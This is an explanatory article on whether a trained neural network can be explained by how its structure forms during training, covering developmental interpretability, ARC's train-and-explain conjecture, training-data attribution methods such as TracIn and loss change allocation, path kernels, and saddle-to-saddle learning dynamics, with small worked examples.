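# Explaining a trained neural network by how its structure builds up during training

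## What the hypothesis says and what it assumes

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. What the function does depends on the network's weights, which are adjustable numbers. Large language models have billions or even trillions of them. A training program sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them in many small steps. The finished network often works well without anyone knowing how. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain how trained networks work, "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

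Those attempts are called mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings rather than only its outputs. Most researchers in the field study the finished network, but some have proposed studying how its structure forms. Their idea is that a network's internal organisation builds up over training, so someone who understood saved intermediate versions could use that understanding to explain the final one. The idea has no settled name, and "accretion hypothesis" is only a convenient label.

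### Training, and what researchers look for inside a network

Most networks consist of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The network's activations are the numbers that pass between neurons while it processes an input.

Training needs a score, called the loss, that measures how badly the network does its task. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word), averaged over a lot of text. A loss of 5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1 in 150, and a loss of 2.9 nats means about 1 in 18. *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pythia-160M,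 a small language model, still had a loss above 5 nats after its first 1,000 training steps and ended near 2.9.

Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For every weight, calculus gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. The training program moves each weight a small distance against its slope, works out the new gradient, and repeats:

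wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

Here wₜ is the full list of weights after t steps, ∇L(wₜ) is the gradient of the loss at those weights, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient at each step from a random batch of the training data rather than all of it.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training. Pythia is convenient to study because its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training run, which ended at step 143,000. Naomi Saphra, a researcher who has studied training for over a decade, said in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that even companies that open up a model's internals rarely share its intermediate checkpoints.

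Researchers look for features and circuits inside a checkpoint. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for some property of the input, such as the text being in French, and it may involve many neurons. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as neurons or attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable computation. Attention heads are the components of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. In 2025 OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* described language models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections instead of thousands. It reported that, for simple behaviours, these models contain small circuits that a person can understand and that are sufficient to produce the behaviour.

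Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means switching it off and seeing what the network loses. Stecher and colleagues ablated 51 features of Pythia-160M together, chosen because they had stayed stable over most of training, and the loss rose by 0.90 nats. Ablating 52 narrower features that were active about as often barely changed the loss. The contrast was weaker in the larger Pythia-410M, where the loss rose by 0.52 nats for the stable features and 0.24 for the narrower ones. A large effect shows that the network depends on a component, but not how. Saphra pointed out to Quanta Magazine that a neuron whose removal ruins a model's French may simply interact strongly with everything else.

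### What a network computes, and why it came to compute it

"Explaining" a network can mean working out which computation turns its inputs into its outputs, or why training produced that computation rather than another. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a position paper that Saphra co-wrote, classifies most mechanistic interpretability as descriptive, because researchers identify the computations that a model performs but seldom ask why they developed. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) makes the same observation and treats the study of how mechanisms form as an open opportunity.

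The final weights, together with the network's architecture, fully determine what the network computes. Anyone who has both can run the network on any input and carry out any ablation. If two training runs on different data arrived at exactly the same weights, they would have produced the same network with the same circuits, however training had gone. The history of a run is therefore evidence about function but doesn't determine it. That evidence can save a great deal of work in finding the circuits, but if an explanation based on it conflicts with the final weights, the explanation is wrong.

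The two imaginary runs would have different origins, but examining their shared weights would not reveal the difference. Explaining a network's origin therefore requires looking at the data and the order of events in training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on AI alignment, argues that structure in the data determines structure in the model, which determines how the model behaves on new inputs.

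A network's weights determine its function, but that function may still be hard to work out from them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment, argues that a network's training history might be indispensable in practice. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could recover how the original worked from the scrambled code. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) argues that if someone did this to a network's weights, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and an observer who had watched the structure form would be far better placed. This worst-case argument gives no reason to think that ordinary gradient descent scrambles networks to anything like this degree, and experiments still need to establish whether history is useful for ordinary networks.

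### The weak form: history as evidence

The weak form of the accretion hypothesis is that a network's training history is useful evidence about the final network. The best-known statement of it is Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), published in The Gradient. The title is her name for methods that look only at a model's final state. Her opening example is the cuckoo. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a gracious host. This explanation fits a single observation of the nest quite well, but it fails once one considers how the cuckoo's habits evolved.

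Saphra borrowed from biology several ways that someone who sees only a trained network's final state could misread it. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, having served a purpose earlier in training that it has since lost. Some features may form only where others already exist, as a complex eye requires light-sensitive cells first. Properties may compete, so that the growth of one explains the weakness of another. Some structures may be side effects of training that never did anything for the network. Each of these claims about a network's past also affects how one should interpret its final state, because a vestigial neuron and a working one can look much the same in a snapshot.

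In one of her own projects, her co-authors had trained text classifiers repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and found that the finished models fell into distinct clusters that behaved differently on new kinds of input. They suspected that each run had entered one of several basins, which are regions of low loss separated by regions of higher loss. But the same pattern would appear if all the runs were heading for the same solution at different speeds. Comparing the final models could not show which explanation was right, but examining checkpoints from training could. Models near the centre of a cluster became more tightly connected to it as training went on, which showed that runs could get trapped, though some did escape to the better cluster.

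She proposed that researchers take any analysis they plan to run on the final checkpoint, run it on several earlier ones too, and see whether the conclusion still makes sense. She also acknowledged that causal claims need interventions, not just observation of training, and that some claims can be supported without studying training history, just as people knew that eyes see long before anyone had a theory of evolution.

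The untrained network is one of the more useful checkpoints to include. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's activity as a few active features at a time, produce plausible-looking features even when the model's weights are still random. A method that finds meaning there may be picking up patterns in the input text or in the researcher's expectations. Timing is also evidence, because a structure responsible for an ability should appear at about the same time as the ability. Saphra described to Quanta Magazine a language model in which an internal structure formed and rapid improvement on difficult grammar followed immediately.

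The weak form is hard to reject outright, since extra evidence from training can hardly hurt, apart from the time it takes. It is unclear how much this evidence reveals that a careful analysis of the final weights would miss.

### The strong form: assembling the explanation from changes

The strong form is a much bigger claim, that one can explain the final network by combining explanations of the successive changes that produced it. Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) set out a research agenda in this spirit in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by the key steps of its growth from an embryo. In the agenda, the key steps are phase transitions, which are relatively sudden changes in a network's behaviour or internal structure. The researchers proposed to detect these transitions with tools from singular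 learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. They hoped that an understanding of the transitions, "integrated over the course of training", would give a new view of the final network's computational and logical structure.

They credited Saphra with much the same basic idea. In the discussion under the post, Hoogland said the difference was the emphasis on phase transitions as described in singular learning theory.

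Hoogland and colleagues used an analogy from logic to explain what "integrated" might mean. In the simply typed lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, every program corresponds to a proof and can be read as a record of its own construction, showing which basic parts were combined, by which rules and in what order. They proposed treating the history of phase transitions as a similar record, with each transition acting as a deduction rule. The "program" inside a trained network would then be some combination of that record and a body of learned knowledge that is less universal and more perceptual.

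They offered this as a guiding intuition, and it should be used with care. A program in the lambda calculus contains every step of its construction, whereas gradient descent overwrites the same weights with each change. A record of training therefore exists only if someone saved it, and the final network may no longer have the parts that the early entries describe. Daniel Murfet, one of the four authors, guessed in the discussion that there would be no need to "rewind" SGD and watch a structure form step by step, because the information needed to understand it would be present at the transition. On that view, the explanation is the sum of a fairly short list of transitions.

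ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) states the hypothesis more exactly in its "train and explain" formulation. Let T be a training algorithm that takes a random seed s (fixing the initial weights and the choice of data) and produces the final weights. The conjecture is that for every such T there is an explaining algorithm E that also takes s, runs for at most a constant multiple of T's running time, and produces an explanation π. E runs alongside T and "builds up" π as T builds structure into the weights.

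To count as an explanation, π must be useful for estimating the network's average output. Running the network on N random inputs and averaging the outputs gives an estimate with an expected squared error of Var/N, where Var is the variance of the output across inputs. ARC asks for an estimator that takes the weights and π and does at least as well on average in about the same running time. The estimator must not assume that inputs it has not tried resemble those it has, because it could then pass by sampling, without using π.

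ARC expects that the explanation, π, could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, who are not its intended readers. This removes one obstacle, since nobody has to understand a billion small changes, but it also means that success would not give researchers the kind of readable account that Hoogland and colleagues had in mind.

So far, ARC has shown much less than it conjectures. In 2025 it reported substantial but partial progress on a network with two layers of weights, where training changes only the second layer. In its 2026 research overview, ARC acknowledged that it does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of identifying structure and turning it into a useful explanation. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC that year, wrote in *Returning to ARC* that the whole plan depends on the assumption that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than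 finding it by gradient descent. He put the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a former ARC researcher argued that any explanation of limited size must choose which of a network's endless regularities to account for, and that nobody knows how to make that choice. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan no longer requires this choice, because the explanation covers the structure that the model acquires "over the course of training", while the estimator handles unstructured detail by computing for longer. As Christiano largely concedes, this mostly shifts the difficulty, since the whole plan now depends on recognising structure as it forms.

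### What would have to be true

Hoogland and colleagues listed four ways in which their own agenda could fail, under the heading "Axes of Failure":

- Transitions are too infrequent. A few large structures form suddenly, but the network acquires almost everything else gradually, with no marker of the change.
- Transitions are too frequent. Some part of the weights is nearly always in transition, and concentrating on transitions simplifies nothing.
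- Transitions are too large. Each one involves most of the network, and researchers have to reinterpret the whole thing every time.
- Transitions are too isolated. Important structures do form this way, but there is no meaningful way to combine them into an account of the final model.

The list covers the size, number and fit of the pieces, but it omits whether a piece is still there at the end of training, whether anyone could recognise it if it were, and whether the early network is a good place to start. Adding these gives five assumptions. The strong form of the hypothesis needs all five, while the weak form can hold even if several are false, because finding that an early structure vanished is still informative.

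**Changes come in separable pieces.** If each stretch of training altered every computation, an explanation of the change would be as long as an explanation of the network. The assumption fails if the changes can't be separated, or if the pieces don't fit together afterwards. As evidence that changes stay local, Hoogland and colleagues cited work from 2018 and 2021 in which networks did most of their learning, or could do all of it, within a small number of directions in the space of weights. This evidence is weaker than it may sound, because moving in a single direction can slightly change every weight in the network.

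**The hypothesis assumes that structure, once formed, persists or changes traceably.** What happened at step 1,000 can explain the final network only through whatever survives from that step. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues ranked the features present at step 1,000 by how widely they were active. They could trace 43% of the most widely active quarter to the end of training, but only 0.6% of the least widely active quarter.

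**The same structure is recognisable at two checkpoints.** Features carry no labels, so researchers have to choose a test for whether two features are the same, and a feature can disappear from the record while remaining in the network. Stecher and colleagues matched features whose activity over 20,000 positions of text had a correlation of at least 0.5 from one checkpoint to the next. By that test, the 51 stable features were already close to their final form at step 1,000. Yet the direction in which each one pushed the network's activity, and so its influence on the output, was still almost unrelated to its final direction. Whether these are the same features depends on whether one identifies a feature by what activates it or by what it does. An explanation that assumes the final feature is as it was at step 1,000 would be right about what activates it but wrong about its effect on the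 output.

**Early networks are easier to understand than the final one.** Otherwise there is little reason to start from the beginning of training. Behaviour does start simple. Biderman and colleagues review 2025 work in which a language model's predictions first track how common each token is, then which token tends to follow the previous one, then longer sequences. But a network that behaves simply may still be complicated inside. Features in the Pythia models appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards, so an early checkpoint may be full of short-lived structure. Some structure also exists before training, since about a third of the stable features were already weakly active in the untrained network.

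**The detected changes cover most of what matters.** Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that enough of a network's knowledge, though not all of it, emerges in phase transitions, and they made testing this an immediate priority. How much is enough depends on the purpose. John Wentworth, commenting on the agenda, argued that transitions are what matter for safety, because slow change gives observers time to see where behaviour is heading and sudden change does not. That is a good reason to work on detecting sudden change, but a full account of the final network must explain a circuit that formed slowly over 100,000 steps as well as one that formed in 500. Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment research, but in her later review she was not convinced that phase transitions should be its central object. She would have focused instead on how networks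 generalise, with or without transitions.

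## Why the sum of the training updates is not yet an explanation

For plain gradient descent, part of the accretion hypothesis is true by arithmetic. Each step subtracts the learning rate (the step size η) times the gradient, so adding up all T steps gives

w_T = w₀ − Σₜ η∇L(wₜ), for t = 0 to T − 1

The final weights are exactly the initial weights minus the sum of everything that training subtracted. This also holds for SGD, which computes each gradient from a batch. With momentum, which carries over part of earlier gradients, the updates still add up to the total change, but each update is no longer a multiple of the current gradient.

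The sum of the updates gives the total change in the weights, but it doesn't show how each update affected the network's behaviour. It also ignores order, since adding the recorded updates to the initial weights in any order gives the same final network. Turning the sum into an explanation requires dividing the network's function among the updates, which is difficult even for a tiny network.

### A network with two weights

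Suppose a network multiplies its input x by one weight and then another, computing w₁w₂x. It trains on a single example, x = 1, with a target of 1, so the product w₁w₂ should become 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Both weights start at 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.5.

Each step raises w₁ by 0.5(1 − w₁w₂)w₂, and w₂ by the same expression with w₁ at the end. Because the weights start equal, they stay equal. The first step adds 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0495 to each, which takes them to 0.1495 and the product from 0.010 to 0.022. Over eight steps, the product runs:

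0.010, 0.022, 0.050, 0.108, 0.225, 0.434, 0.714, 0.933, 0.997

How much of this did the first step contribute? There are at least four reasonable ways to count.

| Way of counting | First step's share | Sum of all eight steps' shares |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the product when the step happened | 1.3% | 100% |
| Share of the total change in the weights | 5.5% | 100% |
| Drop in the product if its update is subtracted from the final weights | 9.8% | 169% |
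| Drop in the product if training runs one step shorter | 6.4% | 52% |

Subtracting the first step's update lowers the final weights from 0.998 to 0.949 and their product from 0.997 to 0.900. Skipping that step during training lowers the product only to 0.933, because the remaining seven steps still raise the weights from 0.1. Skipping any other step has the same effect, since the weights just stay unchanged for one turn, so each of the eight steps is credited with 6.4% of the product.

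The first three counts disagree because the weights interact. The final product is (0.1 + all updates to w₁) × (0.1 + all updates to w₂). Multiplying this out gives many small terms, most of which pair an update to w₁ with an update to w₂. Terms that pair the first step's update with a later one make up 0.084 of the final product, far more than the 0.012 that the first step added at the time. Neither step would have produced these terms alone. Counting changes as they happen credits them all to the later step. Subtracting updates from the final weights credits them in full to both steps, which is why the shares add up to 169%. Splitting them evenly gives the first step exactly 5.5%, the same as its share of the weight change.

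If a network's output were the sum of its weights, those three counts would agree. Retraining with one step left out would still give a different answer, because the later steps respond to the remaining error and partly make up for the missing step.

All four numbers are correct answers to different questions, and the training record doesn't determine which question to ask. The first step contributed mainly by making later steps larger. At the start, raising w₁ by 0.01 raises the product by only 0.001, but by the end the same change raises it by almost 0.01. Real networks have interactions like this throughout, because they multiply the outputs of one layer by the weights of the next.

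### Dividing up the fall in loss

Several exact or nearly exact decompositions of training exist, and each has to choose one way of counting. *LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) introduced loss change allocation, which divides the fall in training loss among the weights. For every weight at every step, the method multiplies the slope of the loss by the change in the weight. The result is negative when the change helped to lower the loss and positive when it hurt. The slope was calculated over the whole training set, even though training used small batches.

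The slope changes during a step, so they averaged its values at the start, middle and end, with the middle counting four times as much, and divided steps into smaller ones where this was still too inaccurate. Using only the starting slope overstated the fall in loss in all nine of their training set-ups, by 75% in the mildest case and more than fortyfold in the worst. The refined method came within 0.3% of the true total.

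The results don't look much like pieces being added one at a time. In the image classifier ResNet-20, an average of 50.7% of the weights helped at each step, and almost all the rest hurt. Most weights helped about half of the time, so the group that helped kept changing. Weights also reversed direction once every 6.7 steps on average, so later movement undoes most of the movement in the sum of updates.

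In the same network, the changes to the first and last layers raised the loss when summed over training. Freezing the first layer at its random initial values prevented that layer's contribution to the loss but didn't improve the result, because neighbouring layers then lowered the loss by less. Freezing the last layer did improve the result. A layer's allocated total is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if that layer didn't train. It is an even worse guide to whether the network needs the layer, since a frozen layer gets a total of zero even though every prediction passes through it.

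The split also depends on the route training took. In the two-weight example, each weight gets half the credit for the fall in loss. If w₁ had instead risen to 0.998 before w₂ moved, the final network would be identical, but w₁ would get 17% of the credit and w₂ 83%.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) instead divides the fall in the loss among training examples. Its method, TracIn, starts from an idealised run that trains on one example per step. The influence of a training example z on the prediction for a test example z′ is the total fall in the loss on z′ over the steps that used z. Summed over all training examples, these influences equal the total fall in the loss on z′ over the whole run. In the two-weight example, TracIn would give the single training example all the credit, and 2.5% of that credit would come from the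 first step. This is the fifth answer to the earlier question.

Real training uses many examples in each step, and there is no obvious way to divide the resulting fall in loss among them. Pruthi and colleagues therefore approximated the influence of each example by comparing gradients:

influence of z on z′ ≈ Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example. The dot product is large when the weight change that lowers the loss on z would also lower it on z′. Replaying every step usually takes too much compute, so the practical version adds up this quantity at a few saved checkpoints.

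TracIn is useful in practice. When Pruthi and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in a set of small photographs to wrong ones, ranking the examples by their influence on themselves put over 80% of the wrong labels in the first fifth of the list. The two rival methods put fewer than half there. Scores from the 30th checkpoint picked out more mislabelled deer and frogs, and those from the 150th more trucks, probably because the network learned these classes at different times. In a network that classified handwritten digits, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than the last checkpoint did, because by the end the loss had flattened and its gradients carried little information. These results are some evidence for the weak form of the accretion hypothesis, at least for the question of which data mattered.

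Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual loss changes at individual steps. This is limited evidence that the contributions add up, because a correlation can be high even when every estimate is too large, which was the error that Lan and colleagues found. Pruthi's group had also lowered the learning rate for this experiment, which makes the approximation more accurate. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls the assumptions of the method's idealised version unrealistic in practice. With momentum or optimisers that adapt the step size for each weight, scores of this kind no longer follow the updates made during training, so *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) recommends treating them as a measure of gradient similarity along the run.

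### The network as a sum over its training examples

In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) decomposed the network's output itself. He argued that gradient descent always produces something close to a kernel machine. This older kind of model keeps its training examples and predicts by comparing a new input with each of them, using a similarity function called a kernel.

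The derivation takes three steps. First, let the learning rate shrink towards zero, so that the weights follow a smooth path. Second, use the chain rule to write the speed at which the output y changes for a new input x:

dy/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ), where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

L′ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output on training example xᵢ, and Kₜ measures how much a weight change that raises the output on xᵢ also raises it on x. The third step is to add this up along the whole path, which gives the final output as the untrained network's output plus one contribution from each training example. The sum of Kₜ over the path is called the path kernel.

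Domingos concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that this casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data. The theorem doesn't really support so strong a conclusion. In an ordinary kernel machine, the coefficient on each training example is the same for every new input, but as Domingos noted, in his formula it depends on the input. The similarity function, or kernel, also changes during training. In the two-weight example, Kₜ equals w₁² + w₂², which grows from 0.02 to almost 2. This hundredfold growth is most of what training achieved, but the formula includes it without explaining it. The kernel contains whatever the network learned about which inputs resemble each other, so we would still have to explain the kernel.

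Later work has mostly corrected the assumption of infinitely small steps. Bell, Geyer and colleagues showed in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) that the steps used in practice deviate enough from the smooth path to cause significant error. They obtained an exact formula by following the straight line from each set of weights to the next, while holding the training gradients at their values from the start of the step. In general, this formula gives a separate kernel machine for every training step. These reduce to a single kernel machine if the slopes L′ᵢ stay constant throughout training, as they do for the standard classification loss when one treats log-probabilities as the network's output.

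Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning*, derived the terms that the original formula leaves out at the next level of accuracy. One depends on the curvature of the loss and is proportional to the learning rate. SGD adds another, which combines the randomness of the batches with the curvature of the network's output. According to *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026), varying the learning rate over training only gives some moments more weight than others. These corrections make the formula more accurate, but even an exact version would be a sum over every example and every step, with no circuits or features in it.

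### Reading the updates one by one

A more direct approach is to look at individual updates and ask what the network learned from them. A 2023 toy experiment did this with three-layer language models trained on Wikipedia text. The experimenters recorded how each piece of text changed every weight, except those in the layers that convert words into numbers and back. The excluded layers held most of the weights, but the record for one small model still took about 882 gigabytes. The experimenters kept the 1,000 largest changes from each step, collected the texts responsible for them, and looked for words that were unusually common in those texts. They then ablated the neurons concerned to see whether predictions of those words changed.

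During training, texts containing "war" often caused large changes to one neuron in the last layer. Ablating that neuron changed 56% of the predictions in which either the intact or the ablated network predicted "war". Its activations on "war" did not stand out from those of its neighbours, so in this case the training record pointed to a neuron that a simple look at activations had missed.

The method worked for few neurons, though. It linked texts to 46 neurons and found some connection to particular words in 23 of them, about 2% of the neurons it covered. Nearly all the successes were in the last layer, and none were in attention heads. The experimenters also tried several rules for choosing the words and kept one that gave sensible results, which makes chance matches more likely. Because the method looks for unusually large changes to single weights, it would miss a feature shared by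 many neurons if training built it through small changes to each. The experimenters estimated that a complete record for a model the size of GPT-3 would take about 490 exabytes before compression.

### Attributing behaviour to moments of training

More recent studies mostly abandon the complete sum. They examine when a piece of data mattered and for what, then test the findings by changing the training run.

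*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) measured how the influence of one example on another changes over training. At a given checkpoint, the researchers sampled many slightly different sets of weights and checked whether the losses on the two examples rose and fell together. If so, counting one example more heavily in training should help the network with the other. The researchers expected, based on singular learning theory, that influence could peak or change from helpful to harmful when a network moves from one kind of solution to another.

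They first tested this on a small network that learned which properties belong to which animals and plants. While it was learning to tell animals from plants, training on "dog" helped it with "sparrow", because both are animals. Once it began to separate mammals from birds, training on "dog" made it worse at "sparrow". Retraining without "dog" showed the same pattern. They also removed examples for short periods during training, and removal did the most damage when the measured influence was highest.

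The change of sign is a problem for any method that adds up contributions over the whole run. An example that helped early and harmed later could get a total near zero. Lee and colleagues point out that such a total might correctly describe the example's overall effect while hiding its effect at each stage.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, studied how training data affects induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it. Their method estimates how much each training text affected a score for this copying behaviour, counting only effects on the head's own weights. They then retrained small Pythia models with the most influential texts removed or duplicated. These texts made up at most 10% of all texts in the relevant stretch of training. The heads formed later when the texts were removed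 and earlier when they were duplicated, while removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. Many of the influential texts were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX code or gibberish.

Either way, the heads eventually reached similar strength, so these texts affected when the heads formed rather than whether they did. The influential texts were spread evenly through training, even though the heads appeared quite suddenly. When Chen and colleagues replaced the influential texts in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later steps, the replacements worked too. The heads kept developing even when 95% of the texts in that period were masked. A search for the few updates responsible for an induction head would therefore probably fail, because a sudden change in behaviour can come from many ordinary updates that push in a similar direction.

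Lee and colleagues found that giving repeated patterns more weight just as induction heads begin to form speeds up their formation much more than doing so earlier. Chen and colleagues varied where the texts came from and kept the time of use fixed, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the time of use. Despite their apparent conflict, the two results can both hold if the right kind of text is available throughout training but the network is only ready to use it at certain times.

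Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they leave out indirect effects. Induction heads rely on other heads that copy information from the previous token, so a text could help an induction head by strengthening one of those. They considered adding up influence along the whole chain of components, but found no way to tell which part of the total belonged to which head. This is the same interaction as in the two-weight example, but in a real language model.

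Reinforcement learning adds a further complication because the model trains on its own attempts at a task. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) notes that existing methods for removing an example from one step assume that later training data would stay the same. If the model generates that data, removing an early example changes what it learns from afterwards. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tried to trace behaviour to particular steps in this kind of training. Its scores identified the steps in which any training had happened, but among those steps every method did about as well as random guessing. Even perfect step scores would have raised precision by only about 0.11 over chance, because each step contains many attempts and a single score can't separate them. The original attempts couldn't be scored individually because the training logs had stored only hashes (short codes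 computed from the text).

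## Why gradient descent can learn one piece at a time

Some simple networks learn one pattern almost completely before they make visible progress on the next. This divides their training into meaningful pieces, which adding up a network's updates does not do.

The two-weight network from the previous section shows part of the reason. Each weight's growth depended on the other, so both grew slowly while they were small. If a network contains several such pairs and they grow at different speeds, one pair can finish growing before the next has visibly started.

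### A linear network that learns its patterns in turn

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out how gradient descent learns in a network with two layers of weights whose neurons only add up their weighted inputs. The output is y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices (tables) of weights. A single layer could compute the same function, but the two layers learn it differently because their weights multiply each other.

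The singular value decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, splits the correlations between inputs and target outputs into independent patterns. Each pattern links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs and has a strength s. If the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest pattern might separate animals from plants, and a weaker one might separate mammals from birds.

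The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that each pattern starts with its own separate route through the hidden layer. Let a be the size of the weights leading into that route and b the size of the weights leading out. The loss for the pattern is ½(s − ab)², and gradient descent with very small steps gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

Here τ is one divided by the learning rate, and it sets the unit of time. If a and b start equal, they stay equal, and their product u = ab follows

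τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

The factor u keeps growth slow at the start, and the factor (s − u) slows it again at the end. The solution is an S-shaped curve that starts at u₀ and levels off at s:

u(t) = s / (1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

Setting u to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the pattern, (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1). Stronger patterns come first, roughly in proportion to their strength. Suppose there are two patterns, with strengths 3 and 1, that both start at 0.01. The strong one is half learned at 0.95τ, when the weak one stands at about 6% of its final value. The weak one is half learned only at 2.30τ. Other starting sizes give quite different results:

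| Starting size u₀ | Strong pattern half learned | Weak pattern's progress at that time | Weak pattern half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.49τ | 0.01% | 6.91τ |
| 0.01 | 0.95τ | 6% | 2.30τ |
| 0.5 | 0.27τ | 63% | at the start |

Smaller initial weights delay each rise but don't make it slower. Going from 10% to 90% of the final value takes about 2.2τ/s whatever the starting size, so the stages separate more clearly when the weights start smaller.

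A network with only one layer of weights would not learn in stages. The equation would be τ dw/dt = s − w, and the network would have half learned both patterns at the same time, t = 0.69τ.

The two-weight network is a single pattern with s = 1 and u₀ = 0.01. Its learning rate of 0.5 makes τ equal to two steps, so the formula predicts that the network will be half trained after 4.6 steps. It reached that point between the fifth and sixth steps, because steps that large lag behind the smooth curve.

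Saxe and his co-authors tested the formula on 32 items, each with 1,000 features arranged in a family tree. They started the network from small random weights instead of the convenient weights assumed in the derivation, so the patterns could compete for the same neurons. Competition delayed learning, but the formula was still a reasonable approximation. It also worked fairly well for a network whose neurons applied tanh, an S-shaped function, to their summed inputs. Saxe and his co-authors warned that this agreement probably depends on the problem.

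### From one saddle point to the next

When a and b are both zero, the gradient is zero because the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight. This is a saddle point, since the loss falls if a and b increase together and rises if they move in opposite directions. Training that starts near a saddle point moves away from it very slowly at first.

In the example with two patterns, the loss at this first saddle point is ½(3² + 1²) = 5. Once the network has learned the strong pattern and almost nothing of the weak one, it is near a second saddle point, where the loss is 0.5. The loss stays near 0.5 until the network has learned enough of the weak pattern to lower it noticeably, and then it drops to zero. The loss curve is a series of plateaus and drops, and researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

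The second saddle point is also where a network with a single hidden neuron would finish training, since one neuron can represent only one pattern. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) showed this more generally in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. At any point where a narrow network has zero gradient, a neuron can be added either with zero weights (for common neuron types) or as a copy of an existing neuron, with the two splitting the original's output. The wider network computes the same function and also has zero gradient. Two neurons with identical weights also receive identical gradients, so they stay identical and the network keeps behaving as if it were narrower. The same arguments apply to attention heads and to the filters in image networks.

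In saddle-to-saddle training, the network moves from a solution that needs a certain number of units to one that needs slightly more. This would be convenient for the accretion hypothesis, because a checkpoint saved on a plateau would contain a complete solution for a smaller network, which should be easier to understand than the final one. But Zhang and colleagues do not know whether they have found every kind of point where training can stall, so a plateau in an unfamiliar network might not correspond to such a solution.

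They also distinguished two reasons why one piece gets ahead of the others. In linear networks, the reason is the data. All the hidden neurons grow together along the direction of the strongest pattern, so the new piece is a direction shared by the whole layer. In a simplified form of attention, the reason is the random starting weights. Each head's growth rate depends on the square of its own size, as in dv/dt = v², so the largest head pulls further and further ahead, and the new piece is a single head. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

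This affects what someone comparing two checkpoints would find. In the simplified attention model, they could identify the head that formed, though another head might have formed with a different random seed. In the linear network, the data determine the order of learning, but every neuron changes a little, so there is no new component to identify.

Zhang and colleagues checked the distinction by changing the networks and the data. When three patterns had equal strength, the linear network lost every plateau except the first, while the attention model still had its plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding neurons to the linear network hardly affected its loss curve, but adding heads to the attention model shortened its plateaus, because the largest starting values are closer together when there are more heads.

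The paper's analysis of how training moves between saddle points covers only two-layer networks, and part of it is heuristic. Deeper networks behaved similarly in the paper's simulations, but for these it offers only a conjecture. It is also unclear which layers of a transformer would take on new units at each stage, or whether a deep network might grow by bringing whole layers into use.

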